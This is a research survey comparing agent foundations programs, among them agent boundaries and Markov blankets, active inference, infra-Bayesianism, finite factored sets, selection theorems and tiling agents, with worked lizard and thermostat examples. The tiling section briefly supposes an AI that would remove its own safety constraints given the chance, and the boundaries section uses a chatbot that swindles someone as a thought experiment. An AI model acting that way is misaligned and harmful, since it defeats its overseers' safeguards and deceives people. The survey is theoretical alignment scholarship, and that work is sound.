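David "davidad" Dalrymple hoped to use boundaries in a formal specification of safety. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him naming "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favorite target for a powerful AI. Most of his requirements were prohibitions, because he wanted to prevent a catastrophe rather than capture everything people value. The AI would have a formal model of the world, and the specification would list the violations of Markov blankets (statistical boundaries) that the AI must not cause.

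Lakin thought that locating and protecting the important boundaries would provide much of what people mean by AI safety, though clean air and water would need separate rules. Davidad aimed to formalize prohibitions on harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He also saw that protection could go too far, since an overzealous guardian would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumor even if the patient wanted it removed.

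### The case of persuasion

Suppose a chatbot talks someone into handing over their savings. Every word reaches the victim through their eyes or ears, which belong to the passive boundary. Given the state of the victim's brain and what is on the screen, the chatbot's internal state adds no information about what the victim will do next, so infiltration is zero. Infiltration is high in surgery, because the surgeon's knife changes the inside of the body directly. Ranked by leakage alone, the scam would therefore count as safer than the surgery.

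Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary, because Bailey's own decision rule led to its opening. Similarly, an operation doesn't violate a patient's boundary if the patient consents to it.

The swindle is a harder case. If a decision rule is whatever predicts the victim accurately, a good rule will predict that the victim falls for this kind of lie, so the chatbot has acted in accordance with the rule. The rule could instead describe how the victim decides when well informed and thinking clearly. But someone would then have to judge which influences are legitimate, and boundaries were meant to avoid such judgments. The definition might still cover a drug or a campaign of pressure that destroyed the victim's ability to make decisions.

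Critch considered it an open question when people should let others change their preferences. Bayes' law is a rule for changing beliefs, and he knew of no equivalent for preferences. He suggested looking at embryos, whose cells open and close channels to their neighbors as they build a body. He also had a fuller idea of "boundary protocols", which would govern when one agent may cross another's boundary. In davidad's view, these would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

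Lakin raised the related difficulty that someone with a detailed scan of another person's brain, and the means to simulate it, could predict that person so well that the boundary would no longer mean much to the predictor. Taking the scan would count as exfiltration, so Critch's measure could register it, but the measure would miss any persuasion that followed.

### Which variables make up the boundary?

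Garrabrant welcomed Critch's definition, particularly because it tracks inward and outward influence separately, which finite factored sets could not yet do. But he thought the split between active and passive parts was too neat, since some features of a boundary may be controlled by both the viscera and the environment, and others by neither. Critch proposed assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, but Garrabrant found this too approximate. He also objected to the use of clock time, because he thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about which variables make others independent, so a theory of one should not take the other as given.

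A more basic problem is that agents move. In November 2023 Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket could represent an agent's boundary. Suppose a model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables, so any set that surrounds the grasshopper if it hops left will surround only grass if it hops right.

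Wentworth answered that a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of regions and can be any random variable that makes the inside independent of the outside. It could be "the temperature and lighting at the grasshopper's skin", wherever the skin is. Demski withdrew the argument as a general objection. Wentworth had expected more resistance, so he himself objected that anyone who could pick out this variable would presumably already know where the grasshopper was. One reply was that a person can know the skin's temperature without knowing its location. Wentworth still thought agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but accepted that the simplest version of the idea didn't account for where the agent is.

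The measures also depend on which histories of the world are considered likely. Lenia is a simulated world, related to Conway's Game of Life, in which some patterns, called gliders, move while holding their shape. If a world contains only a glider, almost any way of dividing up that world will show little leakage, because so little happens. The glider's boundary becomes meaningful only when the world also contains things that could disrupt the glider, such as bullets that it survives. One critic concluded that a definition should start from the causal mechanisms in the world and what happens when someone intervenes on them.

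Google DeepMind (2022) defined agents causally, as systems that adapt their behavior when the effects of their actions change. To test a thermostat, an experimenter could rewire the heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room got cold, so it would fail the test unless the experimenter counted its designer as part of the system, since the designer would have built it differently for such a heater. This test identifies agents without first finding a boundary, but it requires being able to intervene.

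*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) tried to find agents from observation alone. Zarncke simulated simple controllers in a shared environment and recorded their variables without labels. His program grouped variables that carried information about one another, then tested whether each group had an approximate blanket. If the test failed, the program tried again with fewer, larger groups.

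When the simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one. It also merged agents that behaved identically, which Zarncke compares to solar panels in different places that all respond to the sun in the same way. The merging of interacting agents is a serious problem for finding agents by their isolation, because the agents that matter most for safety interact constantly. Zarncke thinks an agent's real boundary lies where the agent can make effective use of its inputs and outputs, and that this boundary is not perfectly tight. The boundary would then depend partly on what the agent is trying to do.

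### How active inference works

Active inference developed from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, explained how active inference extends this theory to action in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. If a man believes he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but his hand stays empty, he can remove the error by giving up the belief or by picking up the cup. Active inference describes both responses with the same equations.

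The theory divides the world much as Critch does, into internal states *I*, external states *E*, sensory states *S* and active states *A*. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket, which means that once they are known, the inside and outside are independent:

$$P(I, E \mid S, A) = P(I \mid S, A)\,P(E \mid S, A)$$

Friston usually applies this condition to the long-run distribution of a system's states, while Critch's measures concern how one moment influences the next.

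Free energy is the quantity that the agent minimizes. Let *o* be an observation, *s* the hidden state of the world, *p* the agent's model and *q*(*s*) its current belief about the hidden state. Then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(s) - \log p(o,s)] = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big)}_{\text{error in the belief}} \; \underbrace{-\log p(o)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

The first term measures how far the current belief is from the one Bayes' law would give, and it is zero when they agree. The second term is the surprise, which is larger when the model assigned the observation a lower probability. Calculating the surprise directly requires summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is impractical in a rich model. Free energy is never smaller than the surprise and is often easier to calculate, so the agent can use it instead.

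Suppose a lizard's model gives a 90% chance that it is in the sun. The model predicts that the lizard will feel warm 90% of the time in the sun and cold 90% of the time in the shade. If the lizard then feels cold, by Bayes' law it should think sun and shade equally likely.

| Situation | Error in belief | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold, still 90% sure of sun | 0.53 bits | 2.47 bits | 3.00 bits |
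| Feels cold, belief updated to 50% | 0 | 2.47 bits | 2.47 bits |
| Walks into the sun, feels warm, updates again | 0 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |

The lizard can lower its free energy by about half a bit by changing its belief. While it feels cold, no belief can bring the total below 2.47 bits, but walking into the sun can.

The lizard's expectation of being in the sun therefore acts as a goal. Kulveit told Filan that without such expectations, an active inference system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable, which is a poor way to find food. The usual solution is a "fixed prior", a belief that evolution has set and experience cannot change. An animal with a fixed expectation of a healthy body temperature can't revise it when cold, so it has to act to warm up. Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed only a few such beliefs, inherited from older systems that regulate the body,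 and that people learn the rest. Someone who has learned to expect to wear a jacket in cold weather, for example, will pick one up on the way out.

### Choosing actions

To choose between plans, an agent needs to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference uses expected free energy, which can be written for a plan π as

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\log \tilde p(o)] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]$$

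where the averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The distribution *p̃* gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) lists this as a basic feature of the theory, that preferences as well as beliefs take the form of probability distributions. The first term is a penalty for expecting unwelcome observations. The second subtracts the amount the agent expects to learn, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

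Suppose the lizard's preferred distribution is 90% warm and 10% cold. One rock is warm on 80% of visits, at random, so the lizard has nothing more to learn about it. Another rock is either always warm or always cold, with equal probability. The expected penalty is 0.79 bits for the familiar rock and 1.74 bits for the unknown one. But visiting the unknown rock would reveal which kind it is, and this information is worth one bit. That reduces the unknown rock's total to 0.74 bits, so the lizard chooses it over the familiar rock. If the lizard had already known of a rock that was always warm, it would have gone there instead, because that rock's total is 0.15 bits.

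The same formula thus produces both curiosity and the pursuit of goals. A LessWrong reference page, *Free energy principle*, lists this balance between exploring and exploiting among the advantages that proponents see over reinforcement learning. However, Beren Millidge and colleagues showed in 2021 that the most direct extension of the earlier formula to the future would discourage exploration. The term in expected free energy that rewards learning is therefore an additional choice, though a sensible one.

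Filan questioned whether perception and action are the same process, since a belief is supposed to change to fit the world and a desire to make the world change. He asked why a person who expects to see their hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a photograph of it, if all that matters is reducing prediction error. Kulveit answered that a convincing enough illusion might work. In the rubber-hand experiment, people see someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, and they start to treat the rubber hand as theirs.

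He agreed that perceiving and acting differ, but located the difference at the edge of the body. A muscle that could only report how far it was stretched would be a sense organ. If it gained a little power to contract until it matched the brain's prediction, it would become an organ of action, while the rest of the system stayed the same. He thinks this predicts that people should have trouble separating what they expect from what they want. Many of the biases psychologists have catalogued look to him like this sort of wishful thinking. These biases are suggestive evidence, but other theories also explain wishful thinking.

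### Do blankets mark real agents?

Active inference can be a useful way to model something already known to be an agent, such as an animal in a maze. Friston's free energy principle is a much broader claim about any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. On some versions, a Markov blanket is enough to treat the inside of the system as forming beliefs about the outside. This is the claim that might help alignment researchers locate agents.

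In 2021, Martin Biehl and colleagues found that papers on the free energy principle had used definitions of a Markov blanket that are not equivalent, and that important steps in the original argument fail without extra, unstated assumptions. They gave counterexamples to one of its central results and concluded that the argument didn't justify interpreting the internal states as Bayesian beliefs. They did not claim to have refuted the general idea.

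Friston and two colleagues replied that these observations concerned an early formulation of the principle. They used the observations to discuss how the parts of a system can influence one another if the system is to have a blanket, and when its inference is exact or only approximate. The reply makes the principle more precise, but if a blanket requires special conditions, researchers have to check for them in each system.

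Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more philosophical objection. Judea Pearl had introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models, to show which variables a reasoner can ignore. In a simple model where clouds cause rain and rain wets the grass, the rain is a blanket between the clouds and the grass, but it isn't a physical boundary like an organism's skin. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Friston's followers had mistaken a feature of a model for a physical boundary in the world. They proposed the terms "Pearl blankets" for the statistical property and "Friston blankets" for the physical boundary, and said that Friston blankets need philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

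More than thirty commentaries appeared with the article in 2022. One argued that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to give each agent a single boundary, and that using extra assumptions to choose one need not be arbitrary. Another held that a blanket's meaning depends on the model that determines it, and set out conditions under which the blanket could be a boundary in space. Separately, Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied that the principle is itself a map, which represents physical systems as if they carried maps of their surroundings. On this view, using the principle doesn't involve mistaking a map for the territory.

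That defense seems sound, but it gives up what an alignment researcher would most want from the principle. If the principle can model almost any persistent thing, finding a blanket does not establish that an agent is there. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, treats blankets as a matter of degree. He assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how nearly independent the inside and outside are there. This resembles how Critch and Zarncke measure leakage in bits.

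### What alignment theorists took and what they rejected

Critch reports that he built his definition from scratch, using Pearl's causal models, because he found it hard to tell from Friston's writing what counts as a decision or an action. After his second draft, he discovered a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with almost the same diagram. He found the similarity encouraging, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that organisms minimize free energy.

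He gives three reasons. First, many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimizing anything. Second, organisms can bargain with one another to save energy for other goals, which he thinks the assumption overlooks. Third, he expects organisms to exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. The second reason seems weak, since the "energy" in the formula is a quantity of information, not fuel. A defender could answer the third by pointing to fixed priors, because an animal that firmly expects to be alive avoids surprise by surviving. But this answer makes it harder to say what behavior the theory rules out, since any goal can be rewritten as an expectation.

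Kulveit is more sympathetic. He thinks alignment would have better prospects with something like a physics of intelligent systems, and he compares active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent. He also suspects that trying to explain everything with free energy is too ambitious. He sees no deep conflict between active inference and reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning in its general form may be able to express the same mathematics, and he describes his preference as partly aesthetic.

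Kulveit's main interest is in agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees. Game theory works well for agents at the same level, but he knows of no equally good theory for the relation between a whole and its parts. For example, a cult wants its members to become more devoted, and the members may approve, yet they seem to lose some of their agency to the group. He told Filan that Cartesian frames can't express this because the agents in them have no goals. He considered mathematics close to active inference a more promising start, but did not claim to have a theory of wholes and parts.

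His group also applied active inference to language models in *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), which treated a model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket, since people read and act on them. The paper argued that language models already fitted the theory, except that the effects of their outputs returned to them slowly, mostly through the text used to train later models. It predicted that as this feedback loop tightened, models would become more aware of themselves and start to change the world to match their predictions. It compared a model trained only on text to someone watching dozens of security cameras, who could find themselves on the screens most easily by waving a hand.

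The paper predates today's AI agents, which see the results of their own actions while they work. The existence of such agents alone doesn't confirm the paper's prediction, because developers now train models directly to complete tasks. Their goal-directed behavior therefore has an obvious cause other than reducing prediction error.

The two communities have met mainly at small events, some of them organized by Kulveit's group for people working on both subjects. In 2024 Lakin, Evan Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri brought together mathematicians and artificial-life researchers to build formal models of boundaries. The speakers included Biehl, the critic of the free energy principle, and Nathaniel Virgo, who spoke about the good regulator theorem. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how a small group then went through his key terms one by one to find out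 what he cared about. It concludes from that discussion that a branch of category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures relate, is a natural language for boundaries. That September, the institute held a workshop, *ACT2Infer* (2024), where category theorists and active inference researchers met to make the principles of active inference more precise.

Work on boundaries has since become more scattered. The last post in Critch's sequence, from December 2022, ended without a plan for the next. After the 2024 workshop, Miyazono sought funding to continue and warned that the mathematical problems the participants had identified might lead well away from Critch's four-part scheme. Zarncke wrote in December 2025 that he knew of no earlier program that used blankets to find agents, and that his own could not yet find them in real-world data. A specification like davidad's would need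 a method that works on such data before an AI could protect anyone's boundary, and would also have to handle the case of persuasion.

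## Do the programs work on the same problems?

If the five programs inherited a common set of problems, the most likely source is the *Embedded Agency* list, which came out before any of them began. The table below compares each program's founding texts with the list's four parts. "Named" means the program's authors name the problem as one they hope to solve or help with. "Inferred" means the reader has to make the connection.

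| Program | Decision theory | Embedded world-models | Robust delegation | Subsystem alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Named (counterfactuals) | Named (maps smaller than the world) | Named (moving goals to a better map) | Named (recognising agents within agents) |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Named (updateless decisions) | Named (non-realizability) | Named as speculative (reflection) | None |
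| Finite factored sets | Named (time and choice) | Named (agents modelling themselves) | None | Inferred (subagents, myopia) |
| Selection theorems | Inferred (coherence theorems) | Named (what world models are) | Inferred (value drift) | Named (inner agents) |
| Agent boundaries | Named (counterfactuals) | None | Named (corrigibility) | Named (mesa-optimizers) |

### What the founders said they were working on

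Every entry in the natural abstractions row comes from Wentworth himself. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (Wentworth, 2019), he claimed that most of the problems on the list reduce to how to throw away information about the world and still predict the parts that matter. An agent smaller than its world needs a map that leaves things out. To make a decision, it has to use the map to predict what would happen if it acted differently, so it must be able to find itself on the map. When it improves the map, it has to carry its goals over from the old one. To keep its parts working towards its goals, it must recognise other agents that make maps, including any inside it. Wentworth then presented his next series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*, as work towards a theory of abstraction for embedded agents.

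Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism as an answer to non-realizability, the problem that the truth may be missing from an agent's hypotheses. It also yields a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They mentioned reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself, only as a more speculative application. Kosoy explained how reflection leads to non-realizability on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent that improves itself has to think about itself, but it can't contain a perfect model of itself, so its hypotheses don't include the truth.

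Garrabrant told Filan that finite factored sets came out of work on time, decision theory and agents that model themselves and each other. Asked how finite factored sets might make AI safer, he gave the example of myopia, which means getting a system to optimise only locally, without looking far ahead. He found he couldn't say what this meant without better notions of time and of where an agent ends. Myopia might help prevent a mesa-optimizer from pursuing distant goals of its own, but that link is an inference. The link through the subagents in Cartesian frames, which have no goals that could conflict, is also an inference.

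Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* asks which "inner agents" an outer optimisation process will select, which is close to the question about mesa-optimizers. It mentions value drift only in passing. Critch worked from his own list of alignment problems, which overlapped with the older list. He restated corrigibility, mesa-optimizers and counterfactuals in terms of boundaries.

### Where the results are

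Authors name the problem in 14 of the 20 cases, so the programs' stated aims overlap a great deal, but their results overlap less. Most of the mathematics is about world-models, including the theorems on translating concepts, the regret bounds, the treatment of variables at several levels of description, and the proofs that capable agents must contain world models. Decision theory has the second most, mainly because of infra-Bayesianism's treatment of predictors.

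Robust delegation and subsystem alignment have received little attention. None of the programs' main theorems addresses whether an agent can trust a more capable successor. The theorem on natural latents might help an agent carry its goals over to new concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell proved it for two observers, not for an agent and its replacement. Wentworth's result about committees bears on subsystems, but it doesn't show how to stop a search from producing an optimizer with the wrong goal.

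### Tiling agents

The line of work closest to the old list is outside the five programs. Demski studies when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no reason to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. For example, an AI's safety constraints do not tile if it would remove them given the chance. MIRI researchers first studied the problem in 2013 for agents that must prove their actions safe, and ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem that agents that reason with probabilities avoid.

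Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling theorems for such agents. A policy π specifies what the agent does after every possible observation. Some actions change the policy itself, as when a robot rewires its circuits. The effective policy eff(π) has the same outward behaviour without the self-modification. In it, the robot only pretends to rewire itself, then acts as the rewired robot would have. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, so that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour:

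$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_1] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_2]$$

Any self-modifying policy then has the same value as its effective version, so an agent that picks the best whole policy never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself. They want a result for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, a requirement they call the Vingean principle. An agent that chooses one action at a time fits this better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second round. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one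 in three chance that its other choice is green, it will press red. That gives it a reason to rewire itself to choose whole policies instead.

Their most developed theorem covers agents that choose one action at a time. It assumes that these coordination failures don't occur and limits each self-modification to changing one response. It also requires the agent to value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and acknowledge that the requirement nearly violates the Vingean principle.

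A more realistic theorem would need a theory of logical uncertainty. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are almost arbitrary because the agent hasn't had time to think. Tiling therefore depends on decision theory, world-models and delegation. This supports Demski and Garrabrant's warning that the complications of embedded agency are entangled. The work also bears on corrigibility, which Demski treats as a question of when an AI trusts people enough not to interfere with their decisions.

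Few people work on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it. The Shallow Review names only him under "Tiling agents". He mentored four people on the project in early 2025, two of whom became his co-authors. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (Demski, 2026), a second paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions that always succeed and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

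Demski hoped infra-Bayesianism would help him prove tiling results for agents that optimise only mildly, and he wanted to extend Critch's earlier work on AI systems that serve several people. Since these were plans to use other researchers' ideas, they show some shared interest but don't yet show that the programs work on the same problem.

### Ideal agents and existing agents

The neglect of robust delegation makes more sense given a disagreement about what a theory of agents is for. Wentworth (2019), in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, distinguished two purposes. One is to design an AI that performs well and keeps its goals as it modifies itself. The other is to describe agents that already exist, such as people, so that an AI can work out what they want. A designer needs only one good design, so benefits most from a theorem that some agent has very strong properties. A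 theorem for describing existing agents has to hold for every agent of some broad kind, even if it establishes weaker properties.

His example was logical induction, a method MIRI published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computation. It was a major advance for design, but it does little to explain a bacterium or a cat.

The Kelly criterion, a betting rule that *Selection Theorems* lists among its existing results, also illustrates the difference. Under this rule, someone who wins 60% of bets at even odds should stake 20% of their money each time. Over enough bets, people who do this will almost certainly end up richer than people who always stake some other fixed share, so a market will tend to select for them. But someone who cares only about average wealth should stake everything every time, although this almost always ends in ruin.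 The rule therefore predicts which bettors will dominate without settling how an ideal agent should bet.

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) describes normative and descriptive work on agency as increasingly separate. MacDermott calls the normative school "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI" and puts infra-Bayesianism in it. Wentworth's work and Critch's boundaries belong to the descriptive school. MacDermott does not classify finite factored sets. They seem to fit either school, because Garrabrant wanted to understand decisions but produced tools that can describe any system. MacDermott compares the two schools to writing a perfect chess program and summarising how an arbitrary program plays, neither of which is just a harder version of the other.

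Wentworth thought that robust delegation mattered mainly for ideal agents, while most problems of embedded world-models were central to both purposes. The results fit this view, since researchers from both schools work on world-models, while work on delegation depends on the normative school. MacDermott thought the normative school's most ambitious hope, building an aligned AI by hand from a theory of ideal agency, had faded as ordinary machine learning advanced.

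The division is not absolute, since Kosoy's wider agenda includes the descriptive problem of recognising agents that are far from ideal. But the division does affect how researchers understand one another. Wentworth suspected that it caused many of his disagreements with Demski.

### Agents or concepts first?

Researchers also disagree about whether to begin with agents or with the concepts agents use. Wentworth begins with concepts, reducing embedded agency to abstraction. He saw that the hardest cases would involve maps that affect what they describe. If a traffic map sends every driver down the emptiest road, that road fills up and the map becomes wrong. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to show how to handle these cases, for instance by sending drivers down different roads at random.

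Demski replied that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. Treating every statement as true or false may work for a map that nobody reads, but paradoxes of self-reference may call for a different logic. He thought researchers might find the right theory by studying only the simple case, but that keeping the harder case in mind would rule out many tempting mistakes.

The theorems about natural latents and condensation do not yet test Wentworth's expectation, because they take the probabilities of the observations as fixed, so the observers' concepts never change what they observe. Even so, Demski has moved towards Wentworth's order of work. In his 2026 update he put most of his hope in condensation, which he thinks could soon help researchers find definitions of agency and corrigibility that still hold when an agent's concepts change. He has not given up the other approach,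 since MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective students, still lists trust between agents as his main subject.

Garrabrant told Filan that he had "stumbled into" a way of identifying good concepts while working on embedded agency. He suggested that the neurons of a trained network might, like the artificial concept "grue", be a poor choice of variables, and that other variables would divide the network's computation more cleanly. But his method looks for independence between variables, while Wentworth's now looks for information that many variables share.

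### Is the list too broad?

The four parts of the list cover choosing, modelling the world, relying on others and avoiding internal conflict, which is most of what an agent does. Work by economists and statisticians also fits under these headings, though few people would say they share a paradigm with MIRI. Economists study how an employer can motivate an employee who knows more than the employer does, and Demski and Garrabrant describe robust delegation as a special case of this principal-agent problem. Statisticians study how to learn when every available model is false.

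This objection holds for the headings, so the many "named" entries in the table are weak evidence that the programs share problems. It is less convincing for the ten or so specific problems that Demski and Garrabrant put under the headings, but the programs overlap less on those. Natural abstractions and factored space models both address how to combine models of the same world at different levels of detail. Infra-Bayesianism is the main attempt among the five to handle reliable predictors. Demski does most of the work on reasoning about a smarter successor. None of the programs focuses mainly on logical counterfactuals, which are central to the five-and-ten problem, though Garrabrant's hope of finding a causal order among mathematical facts comes close.

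### A stricter test

A shared problem would be more convincing if researchers could state it without using any program's definitions and agreed in advance on a test for solutions. Natural latents and condensation come close to sharing such a problem, since both address when two agents can translate each other's concepts, but they are closely related theories within one program.

Counterfactual mugging is a better example of a problem shared across programs. Infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and Demski's tiling work all discuss it, and understanding it doesn't require their mathematics. Kosoy and Appel's agent pays, as does a UDT agent, while Garrabrant's theory includes no recommendation. The agreement is not very informative, because UDT's supporters already considered paying the right answer and Kosoy and Appel set out to reproduce UDT's behaviour.

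A version from Demski and colleagues could become a harder test. The agent may lose $10 on heads or gain $100 on tails, and it first sees practice tosses of a coin whose bias it doesn't know. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should pay as long as it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. How to get equally sensible behaviour when the agent learns by calculating instead of watching tosses is still an open question. An infra-Bayesian answer would solve a problem that Demski has stated.

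Researchers can also change a problem as they pass it on, as happened with the agent structure problem. In Garrabrant's version, the structure could be in the system's history, or in whatever process brought the system to someone's attention. A giant lookup table is not a direct counterexample to that version, because it may take an agent to find or build one. Wentworth asked about the structure of the system itself, so the table is a difficulty for his version.

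The most promising candidate for a shared problem may be how to find the agents in a physical description of the world and work out what they want, though the *Embedded Agency* list has no separate heading for it. MacDermott listed finding agents as a descriptive problem with no normative counterpart, but Kosoy's alignment scheme, Wentworth's hope of pointing an AI at human values and davidad's plan to protect people's boundaries all require a solution. Researchers could agree on a simulated world containing several interacting agents with known goals, and see which methods recover the agents and their goals. So far they have used separate examples, such as Zarncke's simple controllers, the gliders of Lenia and Google DeepMind's thermostat.

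## Can the mathematical tools be translated or unified?

Researchers could agree on a problem and still be unable to use one another's solutions if nobody could translate results between their formalisms. A simple way to compare the formalisms is to describe the same small system in each. The example below is original to this report.

### One room in several formalisms

Let *W* be the weather (1 when warm, 0 when cold) and *H* a heater (1 when on, 0 when off). A room is comfortable if exactly one of the two supplies heat, since it is too cold with neither and too hot with both. Let *R* be 1 when the room is comfortable and 0 otherwise. Then *R* = *W* xor *H*, where "xor" gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The heater's controller is meant to make *R* = 1.

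As a Cartesian frame, the system is a table with a row for each policy and a column for each kind of weather:

| Policy | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | too cold | comfortable |
| Always on | comfortable | too hot |
| On when cold | comfortable | comfortable |
| On when warm | too cold | too hot |

A controller with all four rows can both ensure and prevent comfort, so it controls *R*. It can also observe the weather, since for any two of its policies, some row follows one in the cold and the other in the warm. A controller without a thermometer has only the top two rows. It controls the heater, but it can't ensure comfort or observe the weather. The theory relates such tables through morphisms. A morphism sends each option of one agent to an option of another, and each environment of the second agent back to an environment of the first, so that the outcomes match. There is a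 morphism from the two-row table to the four-row one, which represents what the controller gains from a thermometer. But without probabilities, the table gives no reason to prefer one fixed heater setting to the other.

Infra-Bayesianism compares the policies by their worst-case expected reward. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives each option its own credal set. The room fits this scheme if the reward is 1 for comfort and 0 otherwise. If the controller knows nothing about the weather, the sets allow every distribution over *W*. Either fixed setting then guarantees an expected reward of 0, because the weather may always be wrong for it. Tossing a fair coin to set the heater guarantees 0.5, provided that the weather doesn't depend on the toss, and "on when cold" guarantees 1. If the controller knows that the chance of warm weather is between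 0.6 and 0.9, leaving the heater off guarantees 0.6, which is better than tossing a coin.

Now suppose someone sets the heater without regard to the weather. In a finite factored set, *W* and *H* are then independent factors, and *R* depends on both, so *W* comes before *R*. If the weather is warm on 70% of days and the heater is on for 20%, the data are enough to infer this order. If both figures are 50%, any two of the three variables are independent, and the data fit three factorizations equally well. In one of them, the factors are *H* and *R*, and the room's comfort comes before the weather.

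If the heater stays off, *R* = *W*. The sky and the room each reveal the weather, and they are independent given *W*, so *W* is a natural latent over the pair. Suppose warm and cold days are equally common and the heater comes on at random on 1% of days. The state of the room then leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the weather, so *W* is still a good approximate latent. If the heater comes on 20% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits and *W* is a poor approximate latent. If a controller with a thermometer runs the heater, the room is always comfortable and reveals nothing about the weather. The state of the heater now reveals the weather, so *W* is a natural latent over the sky and the heater instead.

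The heater isn't a boundary between the weather and the room. If it runs at random, someone who knows *H* can still work out the weather, *W*, from the room's temperature, *R*. But if it runs exactly when the weather is cold, knowing *H* is enough to work out both *W* and *R*. They are then independent given *H*, so the heater passes the test for a Markov blanket even though the walls let in as much cold as before. The statistical test can't distinguish a barrier that keeps cold out from a heater that compensates for the cold that gets in.

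The table also gives a small selection theorem. Only one row keeps the room comfortable in all weather, so any controller that always succeeds must respond differently to warm and cold. A controller that succeeds at least 90% of the time in each kind of weather must turn the heater on for at least 90% of cold days and at most 10% of warm ones, however it works inside.

| Tool | What someone has to supply | Question it answers |
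|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frame | The agent's options and the possible environments | What can the controller bring about or respond to? |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A reward and a set of distributions for each option | How much comfort can a policy guarantee? |
| Finite factored set | Possible worlds and facts about independence | What does the state of the room depend on? |
| Natural latent | A joint distribution, divided into parts | What do the weather and the room have in common? |
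| Boundary | A distribution and a candidate boundary | Does the weather affect the room only through the heater? |
| Selection theorem | A standard of performance | What must a successful controller keep track of? |

None of these answers contradicts another. The tools differ mostly in focus, and someone designing a real thermostat might want all six answers.

### Where the formalisms conflict

A more serious difference is that infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty with sets of distributions, while natural latents, Critch's measures and active inference each use a single distribution. The choice depends on the axioms a theory adopts for preferences. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preferences lead to a single distribution, whereas axioms that allow preferences to be partial lead to a convex set of distributions.

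A single distribution is a set with one member, so a theorem about sets of distributions also covers ordinary Bayesian agents. Extending theorems about latents and factors to sets is harder, because they rely on independence, which convex sets don't preserve. Suppose that *W* and *R* are both certain to be 0 under one distribution and both certain to be 1 under another. The variables are independent under each distribution because their values are already certain. But a credal set that contains both distributions must also contain their equal mixture, under which the value of either variable determines the other.

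This makes it hard to turn a factored set into a credal set. One could take every distribution in which the weather and the heater are independent and add all the mixtures. But the result would contain every distribution over the four possible worlds, including those in which the heater follows the weather perfectly, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one world counts as independent, and every distribution is a mixture of these. So a credal set can't express that two variables are independent but have unknown probabilities. A theory of decisions doesn't need this information, because mixing never changes the worst-case expectation of a reward, but a theory of time order does. The problem affects only variables within the environment, since an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a separate credal set to each of the agent's options.

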